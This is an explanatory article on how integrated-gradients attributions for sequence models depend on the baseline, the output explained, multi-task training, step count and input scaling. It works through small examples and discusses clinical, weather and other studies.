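# How integrated-gradients attributions for sequence models depend on task setup, input scaling and missing-value encoding

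## What integrated gradients computes for a sequence model

Integrated gradients assigns each value in a neural network's input a signed number, called its attribution, which is that value's share of the difference between the model's output and its output at a chosen comparison input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and analysts have since applied it to images, text, molecules, weather fields and hospital records. They usually treat values with large attributions as important. This needs care with sequence data, because attributions can change with the prediction task, the units of the inputs or the number that stands in for a missing measurement, even when predictive accuracy hardly changes.

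We can treat a sequence model as a function of a table with $T$ rows, one for each time step, and $D$ columns, one for each feature. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025), a paper on explaining time-series classifiers, writes such a model as a map from $\mathbb{R}^{T\times D}$ to $C$ class probabilities. Integrated gradients explains one number at a time, so the analyst first picks one, such as the predicted probability that a patient dies in hospital. We call this number $F$ below. The tables can be large. In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on eleven solar-wind measurements taken every ten minutes for six days. Each event's table therefore has 864 rows and 11 columns, which gives 9,504 attributions.

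People want attributions for different reasons. In medicine, they mostly want to audit models. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that practising clinicians name the need for explanations as a barrier to deployment, and that some regulations require a justification for each automated decision. Weather modellers want to debug their models, and Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool in *GNN-VIEW* that traces a bad forecast back to the input fields behind it. Mayank and colleagues hoped to learn some physics from the ranking of their eleven measurements.

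There is decent evidence that integrated gradients finds inputs on which a model's predictions depend. Fan and colleagues tested six attribution methods on nine combinations of model and task, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. They removed the inputs that each method ranked high or low and measured how far the prediction moved. Integrated gradients beat both a random ranking and LIME in all nine combinations, and beat SHAP in seven. LIME and SHAP are popular methods that query the model on altered copies of the input. A method based on attention weights could be used in six of the combinations and beat integrated gradients in four of them. The test does not show whether a different comparison input would have produced the same ranking.

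### The formula

Let $x$ be the table to explain and $x'$ the baseline, a comparison input of the same shape from which integrated gradients starts. The attribution of the cell at time $t$ and feature $d$ is

$$A_{t,d} = (x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the difference between a cell's observed value and its baseline value. If the two are equal, the attribution is zero, however strongly the output depends on that cell. For example, if the baseline is the average patient, a patient with an average heart rate gets zero attribution for heart rate.

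The second factor is the gradient averaged along the straight line from the baseline to the input. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves along this line, and all cells move together, so at $\alpha=0.25$ every cell has covered a quarter of its distance. At each point, the partial derivative is the rate at which $F$ rises per unit of this one cell. Multiplying this average rate by the difference in input units gives an attribution in the units of the output, such as probability if $F$ outputs a probability.

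Integrated gradients averages gradients over a line because the gradient at the input, though it takes much less computation, can mislead when the network's output has saturated. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), an earlier paper on the same method, documented this in an image classifier. For one photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blanking out those regions raised the score slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997. The network's output had flattened out long before the image reached full brightness, and the remaining gradient had little to do with the camera. The one-variable function $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ shows the same thing. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards, so its gradient at $x=2$ is 0. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and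 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5, and $2\times 0.5=1$ recovers the whole rise.

That recovery is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the slope of $F$ along the straight line is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)=\sum_{t,d}(x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d})\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}},$$

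and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_{t,d}A_{t,d}=F(x)-F(x').$$

If a model predicts a 0.30 probability of death for a patient and 0.08 for the baseline, the positive and negative attributions together sum to 0.22.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Every smooth path from $x'$ to $x$ yields a complete set of attributions, and different paths generally yield different ones. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features that play interchangeable roles in $F$ and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They also concede that the choice is partly subjective. For $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$, the straight line assigns the full change of 1 to $x_1$, since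 $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path. Averaging over the two orders of switching the features on assigns one half to each.

Jang and colleagues observe that with an all-zero baseline, every intermediate point on the straight-line path is the original series with all its values shrunk by a common factor. The relations between time steps stay intact, so the attributions don't reflect what happens when those relations break, and the shrunken series may resemble nothing in the training data. Their remedy keeps random stretches of the series at their original values. On mortality prediction in the MIMIC-III hospital database, they removed the 50 highest-ranked cells one after another and added up the changes in prediction. The total was 0.366 with their method and 0.342 with ordinary integrated gradients, each with a spread of 0.021. The concern is reasonable in principle, but the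 problem seems to have had little effect on this dataset.

### A worked example

Take two features and $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, with the input $(2,3)$, where the output is 6.

Start from the baseline $(0,0)$. The line is $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ on the line and averages 1.5. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $2\alpha$ and averages 1. Hence

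$$A_1=(2-0)\times 1.5=3,\qquad A_2=(3-0)\times 1=3 .$$

Now start from $(1,0)$. The line becomes $(1+\alpha,\,3\alpha)$. The first derivative is still $3\alpha$, with average 1.5, but $x_1$ now has only one unit to travel. The second derivative is $1+\alpha$, and its average is also 1.5. Hence

$$A_1=(2-1)\times 1.5=1.5,\qquad A_2=(3-0)\times 1.5=4.5 .$$

Both pairs sum to 6, because $F$ is 0 at both baselines. Both are correct. In the first the features tie, and in the second $x_2$ has three times the attribution of $x_1$, with the same function, the same input and the same total. An analyst who looked only at the predictions and at completeness would have no hint that anything had changed. (Which baseline suits which question is a matter for a later section.)

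In this example, the output is also 0 if either feature alone is set to 0, so the whole 6 comes from their interaction. The formula divides the 6 between the two features, and the resulting list of attributions doesn't show that they interact. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their method does not address interactions between features.

### Approximating the integral

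The integral rarely has a usable closed form for an ordinary network, so software replaces it with a sum. The 2017 version splits the line into $m$ equal steps and averages the gradient at the end of each step:

$$A_{t,d}\approx (x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} .$$

Each step requires one gradient computation. For $x_1x_2$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, the sum with $m$ steps gives $3(m+1)/m$ for each feature, while the true value is 3. The total is 7.5 with 4 steps, 6.3 with 20 and 6.02 with 300. The completeness gap is the distance between this total and the true difference $F(x)-F(x')$. Checking it takes only two more runs of the model.

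The error can be uneven across features. From the baseline $(1,0)$, four steps give 1.875 and 4.875 where the exact values are 1.5 and 4.5, so the first attribution is 25% too large and the second 8%. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that too few steps can leave a gap and also change the values that the analyst uses for ranking. In both cases above, however, a single gradient at the midpoint of the line gives the exact answer, because the gradients are linear in $\alpha$. Feng and colleagues extend this to a graph network built entirely from polynomial operations. With $L$ polynomial blocks, $2^{L-1}$ well-placed points make the integral exact up to rounding. This guarantee fails if the network contains a standard activation such as ReLU or a standard normalisation layer, so for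 most sequence models the analyst has to test convergence case by case.

The 2017 paper reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and advises developers to check the sum of the attributions and increase $m$ if it falls short. Its recurrent translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which the paper attributes to the network's strong nonlinearity. Fan and colleagues used 50 steps on hospital records. Mayank and colleagues used 128 and report an average completeness gap below 0.01.

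GNN-VIEW uses only four steps by default. Lucatelli and colleagues chose this number using a convergence test on a weather model, with 50 randomly chosen predictions and 50 with large errors. For increasing $m$, they measured the completeness gap and correlated the attributions at $m$ steps with those at $2m$. From four steps on, doubling barely changed the attribution pattern, and on the badly predicted cases four steps recovered a median of 96% of the difference in output. In a closer study of Hurricane Laura, they compared 4 steps with 64, which recovered 99.99%. For a temperature forecast, four steps recovered 99.42%, and only one pair of inputs swapped places in the ranking. However, the completeness gap at four steps varied considerably between predictions and sometimes exceeded 5%, and the team suggests eight steps for users who have a graphics processor.

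Four steps probably suffice there because the model copies the latest value of the field it is forecasting straight through to the output, so much of $F$ should be close to linear along the path. The result does not carry over to a recurrent network on hospital data, though the procedure carries over well enough. Both halves of the procedure are worth running, because the completeness gap alone can mislead. For example, for $F=x_1^2-x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, the true attributions are $+1$ and $-1$. Four steps give $+1.25$ and $-1.25$, but the sum is still exactly 0, the correct total. The gap measures only the numerical error in integrating the total slope along the path, so errors of opposite sign in the individual attributions cancel.

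A similar effect may occur in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which attributes an image classifier's output to 16,384 pathways inside the network. The completeness error was already below 1% at eight steps, the smallest count shown, but the list of the largest contributions needed more steps to stabilize. At 64 steps, it overlapped by more than 0.9 with the 512-step list on the vast majority of images.

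Doubling $m$ exposes the cancelling case because 1.25 becomes 1.125. A correlation would not detect this change because both values shrink in proportion, so the analyst should compare sizes as well as patterns. The percentage gap becomes very large when $F(x)$ is close to $F(x')$, so the absolute gap is more sensible for such inputs.

### Change of comparison and change of model

Once the numerical error is small, an attribution depends only on the function $F$, the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. Two networks that return equal outputs for every input therefore receive equal attributions, even if they are wired differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance. So if an analyst explains the same patient twice with the same input and the attributions differ, either the function or the baseline has changed.

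The comparison changes when the baseline or the explained output differs but the model's function of the raw data stays the same. Moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ above changed only the comparison. The model changes when retraining produces a different function of the raw data. Suppose two thermometers agreed throughout the training data. One training run might produce the model $2x_1$ and another $2x_2$. These models are equally accurate and make the same prediction whenever the thermometers agree. But at the reading $(3,3)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 6 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 6 for the second.

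"Raw data" matters in these definitions because a pipeline usually transforms a record before the network receives it. The relevant function is the composition of the pipeline and the network, which maps measurements in their original units to the output. Many routine choices change both this function and the baseline. For example, an analyst changes both by encoding missing laboratory values as $-1$ instead of 0, retraining the network, and using the record with everything missing as the baseline. Rescaling the inputs can also change both.

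Recomputing attributions on a fixed model isolates the change of comparison. Write $A(F,b)$ for the attributions of model $F$ with baseline $b$. If an analyst goes from an old pair $(F_1,b_1)$ to a new pair $(F_2,b_2)$, the total change splits into

$$\big[A(F_1,b_2)-A(F_1,b_1)\big]+\big[A(F_2,b_2)-A(F_1,b_2)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in attribution from moving the baseline without retraining, and the second is the change from retraining with the baseline fixed in raw units. Suppose retraining changes the model from $F_1=x_1x_2$ to $F_2=2x_2$, and the baseline moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The attribution of $x_1$ at $(2,3)$ then falls from 3 to 0, with 1.5 of the fall due to the baseline and 1.5 due to the model. If the model is retrained before the baseline moves, the whole fall of 3 is due to the model, because $F_2$ ignores $x_1$ whatever the baseline. The split is therefore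 somewhat conventional, and an analyst who reports one should state which model stayed fixed while the baseline moved.

Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline draws no random samples, so it avoids one source of variation that affects some other attribution methods. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how common SHAP estimators sample randomly and can therefore give different attributions from one run to the next, even for a fixed model and input. The paper treats retraining as a separate source of variation that may reflect real differences in model behaviour.

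Retraining changes attributions even when nobody deliberately changes the setup. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which both SHAP and integrated gradients were volatile across random seeds within one architecture. The second bracket above therefore always includes some seed variation, the spread from retraining the same setup with different random initialisations and data orders. An analyst with only one retrained model can't determine how much of the bracket is seed variation.

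*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares models that make the same decision on apparently different evidence, cautions that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two equally accurate models work by different mechanisms. The formula suggests one reason. If the input and baseline are the same, different attributions require only that the two models' gradients differ somewhere along the line between them, possibly on a stretch that no real record resembles. The models' outputs can be identical there, as those of the two thermometer models are at every point from $(0,0)$ to $(3,3)$.

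### A description of the model

An attribution describes $F$, a trained network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, distinguishes attribution from causal effect. A causal effect is what would follow from an outside intervention on a feature. Gradient-based methods compute associations relative to a chosen comparison, and these are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, a mortality model may well assign the drug a large positive attribution even if the drug saves lives.

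The Hurricane Laura forecast shows that the inputs a model relies on can differ from the physical causes of what it predicts. The weather model predicted the storm's rainfall badly. Lucatelli and colleagues found that attributions for the rainfall forecast went mostly to pressure-related fields and high-altitude temperatures, while moisture and wind, which physically drive rain, ranked low or did not appear. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model relies on large-scale circulation patterns because of its coarse resolution. Mayank and colleagues also went beyond attributions to support their claim that sideways deflection of the solar wind is a real signature of the structures they study. They averaged the raw measurements of 676 events, aligned in time, and the deflection appears there too.

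An integrated-gradients attribution depends on the model's gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it can be a poor guide to how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution does not in general imply that increasing the feature increases the output. For example, let $F(x)=4x-x^2$, with baseline 0 and input 3. The attribution is $F(3)-F(0)=3$, but the slope at 3 is $-2$, so a slightly larger $x$ lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the effect of a larger value directly, by changing the value and running the model again, repeatedly if needed.

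## Choosing the task and the output to explain

A single network may predict death, sepsis and length of stay from the same hospital record, and update each prediction every few minutes. An analyst must therefore choose whether to train the network for one task or several, which task's output (called a head) to explain, whether to explain a probability or the logit from which the network computes it, and which time step or forecast horizon to use. Adding or dropping a task changes the network because it requires retraining, while the other choices change only which output of the trained network is explained.

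### Explaining a sum of heads

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be two heads and let $a$ and $b$ be constants. The derivative of $aF_1+bF_2$ is $a$ times the derivative of $F_1$ plus $b$ times the derivative of $F_2$. Integrating along the path and multiplying by $x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d}$ both preserve this, so for the same input and baseline

$$A_{t,d}(aF_1+bF_2)=a\,A_{t,d}(F_1)+b\,A_{t,d}(F_2).$$

Integrated gradients is linear in the output. If an analyst explains the sum of two heads, each cell's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the two heads, so attributions of opposite sign cancel.

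Suppose the features fall into two groups, A and B, with the following total attributions.

| Explained output | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Head 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | B |
| Head 1 + head 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Head 1 + (head 2)/10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | A |

A ranks first for head 1, but B ranks first in the sum. A has the larger absolute attribution for each head, but its two attributions nearly cancel when added. If head 2 predicts length of stay in days and someone changes the unit to ten days, its attributions shrink tenfold and A ranks first in the sum too. (The order flips when the multiplier on head 2 is 4/9.) The patients and the network don't change, so the ranking from the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Explaining each head separately is safer.

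Explaining a weighted sum of outputs makes sense if the sum is a quantity that someone wants to know. Xu, Liu and Liang (2026), in *RiVaT-Fuse*, grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs and patient data. They explain the expected grade, which is the average of the five grades weighted by their predicted probabilities. Because integrated gradients is linear, the attributions for the expected grade are the sum of the attributions for the five probabilities, each multiplied by its grade, and they are measured in grades.

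Analysts can also sum outputs by accident, for example with code that adds up a vector of outputs before differentiating. If the outputs are the probabilities of mutually exclusive classes, they always sum to 1, so every attribution is zero and the mistake is easy to notice. With separate heads, the mistake is harder to notice because the result is a plausible-looking mixture of the heads' attributions.

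### Different heads of one network

Heads that share an encoder can have quite different attributions, so there may be no single ranking of the features that matter to the model as a whole. Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications*, trained one network to predict nine complications of surgery, using data from 67,481 operations at a university hospital. They applied integrated gradients to each head and listed its ten most influential features across the validation patients. Serum creatinine, a standard marker of kidney function, came first for acute kidney injury. Heart rate came first for sepsis, systolic blood pressure for cardiovascular complications, and the type of procedure for wound complications and death.

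The pattern also appears with methods other than integrated gradients. *DTN* (2024) describes a recommendation model with one head for clicks and another for purchases. Its developers shuffled one feature at a time and measured the effect on each task. Some features, such as the number of orders in the past 24 hours, had very different importance for the two tasks.

*MAC-Net* (Rahman, Orka and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions across three outcomes in brain-imaging data from 6,500 adolescents. The network uses the activity of 94 brain regions to predict fluid ability (solving new problems), crystallized ability (acquired knowledge) and a total score. For the fluid and total scores, the top brain features came mostly from a comparison between a hard and an easy version of a memory task. For crystallized ability, the top features also included responses to expected losses and to feedback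 in a reward task. The team doubts that the reward task measures knowledge and suggests that the network picked up attention or motivation instead.

Integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods ranked the features almost identically for every outcome, with rank correlations above 0.996. All three methods used the same networks and the same baseline, so this agreement is weaker support than it sounds. The exact order also varied between the five data splits, so the broad difference between outcomes is more credible than the order of individual regions.

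"Multi-task" in the title of *MAC-Net* refers to the tasks that participants performed in the scanner, which supply the network's inputs. The single-task and multi-task versions therefore differ in their inputs, and Rahman and colleagues compare only their accuracy. Adding the reward task raised the share of variance explained from 0.223 to 0.238 for crystallized ability and left it about the same for fluid ability (0.178 and 0.174). The study shows how attributions depend on the outcome being predicted, but it doesn't test the effect of training several heads together.

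### Logit or probability

A classifier with two classes usually computes a logit $z$, which can be any real number, and converts it to a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{t,d}}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{t,d}}.$$

Explaining the probability therefore weights each point on the path by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99.

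In a one-layer network, this weighting does not change the ranking. The logit's gradient is constant along the path, so the weighting multiplies every attribution by the same factor. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) shows that each attribution is proportional to the feature's share of the change in the logit.

In a deeper network, different features can act on different parts of the path. Take

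$$z=2\min(2x_1,1)+3\max(2x_2-1,0)$$

at the input $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$. Over the first half of the path, $x_1$ raises the logit from 0 to 2. Over the second half, $x_2$ raises it from 2 to 5. The attributions for the logit are therefore 2 and 3. Meanwhile, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 and then to 0.99, so its attributions are 0.38 and 0.11. The logit ranks $x_2$ first and the probability ranks $x_1$ first.

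Each ranking is correct for its own output. The probability is the better choice if people act on the predicted risk itself. The logit is better for showing evidence that arrives after the probability is close to 0 or 1. Comparing the two takes little extra compute, because the analyst can compute the logit's gradients once and multiply them by $p(1-p)$ at each step of the integration path to get the probability's gradients.

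With more than two classes, a single logit is a poor choice of output to explain. Adding the same function, say $5x_1$, to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the attribution of $x_1$ for each logit. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because the added function cancels.

Neither scale removes every problem with saturation. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that, in image classifiers, stretches of the path where the output barely changes can still have a large effect on the attributions. Completeness allows this because the contributions over a flat stretch can be large individually, with opposite signs, and still sum to roughly zero. The paper proposes discarding those stretches, and reports that this made attributions less sensitive to noise and more faithful to the model. Because the discarded stretches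 account for some of the output change, the remaining attributions no longer sum exactly to the full difference.

### Time steps and forecast horizons

Many clinical models make a new prediction at every time step. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examines one that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. A seven-day record has 231 features at each of 2,016 five-minute steps. Each step's prediction has an attribution for every feature at every step, which makes about 939 million attributions per patient for one class. Nearly half of them are zero, because the model's predictions cannot depend on later measurements.

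Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explanation methods to data from two patients and compared the attribution tables for consecutive time steps during circulatory failure. With integrated gradients and the other gradient-based methods, the tables differed sharply between steps only five minutes apart. Each table placed most of the attribution on the current step and almost none on earlier ones. Yadav and Subbian count the sharp differences as a failure of the methods, because a patient's condition should not change much in five minutes.

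The finding is a useful warning, but the evidence is thin because the tables were judged by eye, for one pair of steps per patient. Part of the difference may also arise because the rows are indexed by absolute time step. For example, a model that returns the current value, $F_t=x_t$, puts its whole attribution in row 199 at step 199 and in row 200 at step 200. The two tables have no nonzero cell in common, though the model applies the same rule at both steps. Aligning the rows by time before the prediction would remove this effect. The selected steps are also odd choices to explain. The task asks for predictions only while the patient is not already in failure, so the model probably had no training labels for steps like these.

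They favour methods that learn a mask over the input, which gave smoother results. These methods optimise partly for smoothness, so smooth maps are expected and are not by themselves evidence of a more accurate explanation.

Yadav and Subbian also find it unclear how to combine the tables from different steps. Integrated gradients is linear in the output being explained, so if the baseline is fixed, the average of the tables over an hour equals the table of attributions for the average predicted risk over that hour. Subtracting the table for 2 pm from the table for 3 pm explains the rise in risk between those times, relative to any rise that the model predicts for the baseline. An analyst who wants to know why an alarm went off at 3 pm would probably do better to explain this difference than the risk at 3 pm. Averaging absolute values does not give the attributions for the average risk, because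 positive and negative attributions no longer cancel.

The forecast horizon, or how far ahead the model predicts, raises a similar issue. In *Predicting Events in MOBA Games*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained models on 50,278 recordings of an online battle game to predict events between 1 and 20 seconds ahead. At one second, their transformer predicted the next character to be killed more accurately than the next killer (37.0% against 28.1%). At 20 seconds, it predicted the killer more accurately (17.9% against 14.9%). They suggest that an imminent death depends on who is in the worst situation, while a later kill depends on who is strongest. This would mean that the relevant features change with the horizon, but they compared only accuracy across horizons. They also trained a separate network for each horizon, so any differences in attributions could have come from the change of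 model as well as the change of output. A single network with an output head for each horizon would avoid this problem, as long as the analyst doesn't retrain it between comparisons.

### How joint training changes the model

Training on a second task can change the attributions for the first even if the first task's predictions stay almost the same. This is most likely when two features carry nearly the same information, like the two thermometers in the earlier example. The first task barely constrains how the encoder splits its weight between them, so the second task can determine the split.

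Suppose training on one task gives $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$, while joint training gives $0.2x_1+0.8x_2$ for the same head. At $x_1=x_2=1$, both models output 1. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first model but 0.2 and 0.8 for the second, so the ranking of the inputs reverses.

A small model shows how this can happen. Let the shared encoder pass on a single number, $h=(1-w)x_1+wx_2$, and let both heads output $h$. The target for task 1 is $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and the target for task 2 is $x_2$. The errors on the two tasks are $(w-0.1)(x_2-x_1)$ and $(w-1)(x_2-x_1)$. With squared error, a loss weight of $\lambda$ on task 2, and $s^2$ for the mean squared difference between the features, the training loss is

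$$s^2\big[(w-0.1)^2+\lambda(1-w)^2\big],$$

which is smallest at

$$w=\frac{0.1+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Without the second task, $w$ is 0.1. With equal loss weights it is 0.55, and with $\lambda=3.5$ it is 0.8, as in the jointly trained model above. The best $w$ doesn't depend on $s^2$, so the second task moves the encoder equally far however similar the features are. But with $\lambda=3.5$, the mean squared error on task 1 rises from 0 to only $0.49s^2$. If the features typically differ by 0.01, this is about 0.00005, which would be very hard to see in an accuracy table.

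A real network with a wide encoder can keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ separate and let each head combine them differently, so the effect should be stronger in narrow encoders. When the features are nearly identical, the second task also has little influence on how weight is divided between them, and the random initialisation or a penalty on large weights may matter more. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, trained a small model with such a penalty on one task whose label depended only on $x_1$. As the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ approached 1, the ratio of the two weights went from 1:0 to 1:1, so correlated features can share weight even without a second task.

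A description of the model should include the loss weights and the units of each target, because both affect how the encoder divides its weight. In the two-head example, dividing head 2's units by ten after training only rescaled its attributions. But if the analyst divides the target for task 2 by ten before training, and the head outputs $h/10$, the squared error shrinks a hundredfold. A nominal loss weight of 3.5 therefore acts like 0.035, and $w$ falls from 0.8 to about 0.13.

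Missing labels have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues train three heads with loss weights of 1, 1.2 and 1, and a photograph without a label for one task adds nothing to that task's loss. This is a sensible way to use incomplete records, but it gives tasks with fewer labels less influence. Suppose $\lambda$ is 3.5 in the small model and two in seven records have a label for task 2. If the loss is a sum over the available labels, the effective weight is $3.5\times 2/7=1$, so $w$ is 0.55 instead of 0.8. Averaging each task's loss over its own labelled records restores the weight of 3.5.

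Averaging doesn't help if the labelled records are unrepresentative. For example, if doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who look ill, a head that predicts the result trains the shared encoder mostly on those patients. Two hospitals with identical code and loss weights could then get different attributions for mortality because they order the test for different people. An analyst can check for this by counting the labels for each task and comparing the patients who have them with those who don't.

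### Evidence on single-task and multi-task models

Several studies have compared the accuracy of single-task and multi-task models trained on the same data, but not their attributions. Shickel and colleagues come closest to comparing attributions, but they published integrated-gradients results only for their multi-task model. With all the available data, that model and nine single-task models had no statistically significant differences in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the complication above a random patient without it.

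Another of their measurements suggests that the models did differ internally. They switched off random units in each network 100 times and recorded how much the predictions varied. The multi-task model's predictions varied more in 26 of 27 comparisons. For sepsis after surgery, their variance was 0.0040, compared with 0.0019 for the single-task model, although the two models had nearly equal AUROCs (0.876 and 0.875).

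Other comparisons give similar results for accuracy. *DT-ICU* (Guo, 2026) added a second head to an intensive-care mortality model. The AUROC stayed at 0.98, while precision fell from 0.65 to 0.62 and recall rose from 0.84 to 0.87, so at least some individual predictions changed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares three multi-task models with ten single-task ones on medical, educational and weather data, and finds that the multi-task models don't lose performance. *An Explainable Spatial-Temporal Graphical Convolutional Network to Score Freezing of Gait* takes three-task models of how Parkinson's patients walk and retrains them on one task to compare performance.

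*An Explainable Multi-Task Similarity Measure* (2026) claims that current explanation techniques work only in single-task settings. The surgical study is a counterexample, but direct comparisons of attributions seem scarce. The claim that joint training changes attributions therefore rests mainly on the derivation above and on studies of equally accurate models that differ internally.

Mohamud and Brink placed two digits side by side in each image, choosing the right one independently of the left, and trained networks to name the left one. The weights on the right half started at random values in one network and at zero in another. The networks reached accuracies of 97.8% and 98.1%, respectively. On a sample image, integrated gradients assigned noticeable attributions to the irrelevant right digit in the first network and mostly ignored it in the second.

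They also froze the encoder of a network trained to identify the left digit and trained a new output layer to identify the right digit. Across 1,000 images, the new network's attributions still fell heavily on the left digit, even when the two digits were unrelated. The networks learned their tasks in sequence rather than jointly, but the result suggests that one output head's attributions can reflect features that a shared encoder learned for another task.

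Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, and a transformer to predict the winning team, with accuracies of 70.4% and 70.8%. They then kept only the feature with the highest integrated-gradients score in each input and trained a new network to reproduce the original model's prediction from it. The new network reproduced 71.5% of the LSTM's predictions and 80.0% of the transformer's. The order reversed when the task was to predict which team would kill a boss monster five seconds later, with 72.6% reproduced for the LSTM and 61.1% for the transformer. Which feature was kept may itself reveal the prediction, so these percentages probably overstate how much information the single feature contains.

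An analyst can test the effect of joint training directly by training models with and without it, using several random seeds for each, and computing attributions for the same head, patients and baseline. To be evidence of an effect, the difference in attributions between the two kinds of model has to exceed the variation between seeds within each kind.

However, two models can have similar attribution maps even though one learned to rely on a feature and the other never saw it in training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs in which a watermark was predictive, uninformative or absent. When they tested the classifiers on watermarked images, the watermark stood out in the attribution maps in every case, including with integrated gradients.

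Records in which the redundant features disagree are more informative. At $(2,1)$, the single-task model above predicts 1.9 and the jointly trained one predicts 1.2. If the data contain few such records, the analyst can change only one of the features, though the models may behave unpredictably on inputs they have rarely seen.

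## Scaling the inputs

Blood pressure readings reach three digits, while lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, is usually below 2. Networks tend to train poorly on inputs of such different sizes, so analysts usually scale them first. Standardising subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so that the training values lie between 0 and 1.

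Neither operation changes the attributions if the analyst also converts the model and the baseline to the new units. In practice the attributions often change, because many analysts use a baseline of zeros both before and after scaling, and because they train a new network on the scaled data.

### Affine scale invariance

Suppose a map $T$ replaces each input value $x_i$ with $u_i=\lambda_i x_i+v_i$, where $i$ indexes the cells of the input table. The constants $\lambda_i\neq 0$ and $v_i$ are the same for every patient but may differ between features and between time steps. To keep the predictions the same, we rewrite the model $F$ as $G(u)=F(T^{-1}(u))$, which undoes the scaling and then applies $F$. We also move the baseline from $x'$ to $u'=T(x')$.

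The distance that each cell has to travel is now $u_i-u'_i=\lambda_i(x_i-x'_i)$. The straight line in the new units is the image of the old one, point by point, because $u'+\alpha(u-u')=T\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)$. By the chain rule, the gradient at each of these points is $\partial G/\partial u_i=(1/\lambda_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. The attribution in the new units is therefore

$$\lambda_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

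and $\lambda_i$ cancels. For example, a fever measured in Fahrenheit is 1.8 times as many degrees above normal as in Celsius, but each degree adds 1.8 times less to the predicted risk.

The cancellation happens separately at every $\alpha$, so the numerical sum is also the same in both units for any number of steps. This makes a good software test, because if the two sets of attributions differ by more than rounding error, the analyst has converted something wrongly.

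This property is called affine scale invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves it for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients, which economists know as the Aumann-Shapley method for sharing costs. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines it as invariance under a simultaneous transformation of the function and the features. The proof fails if only one of them changes.

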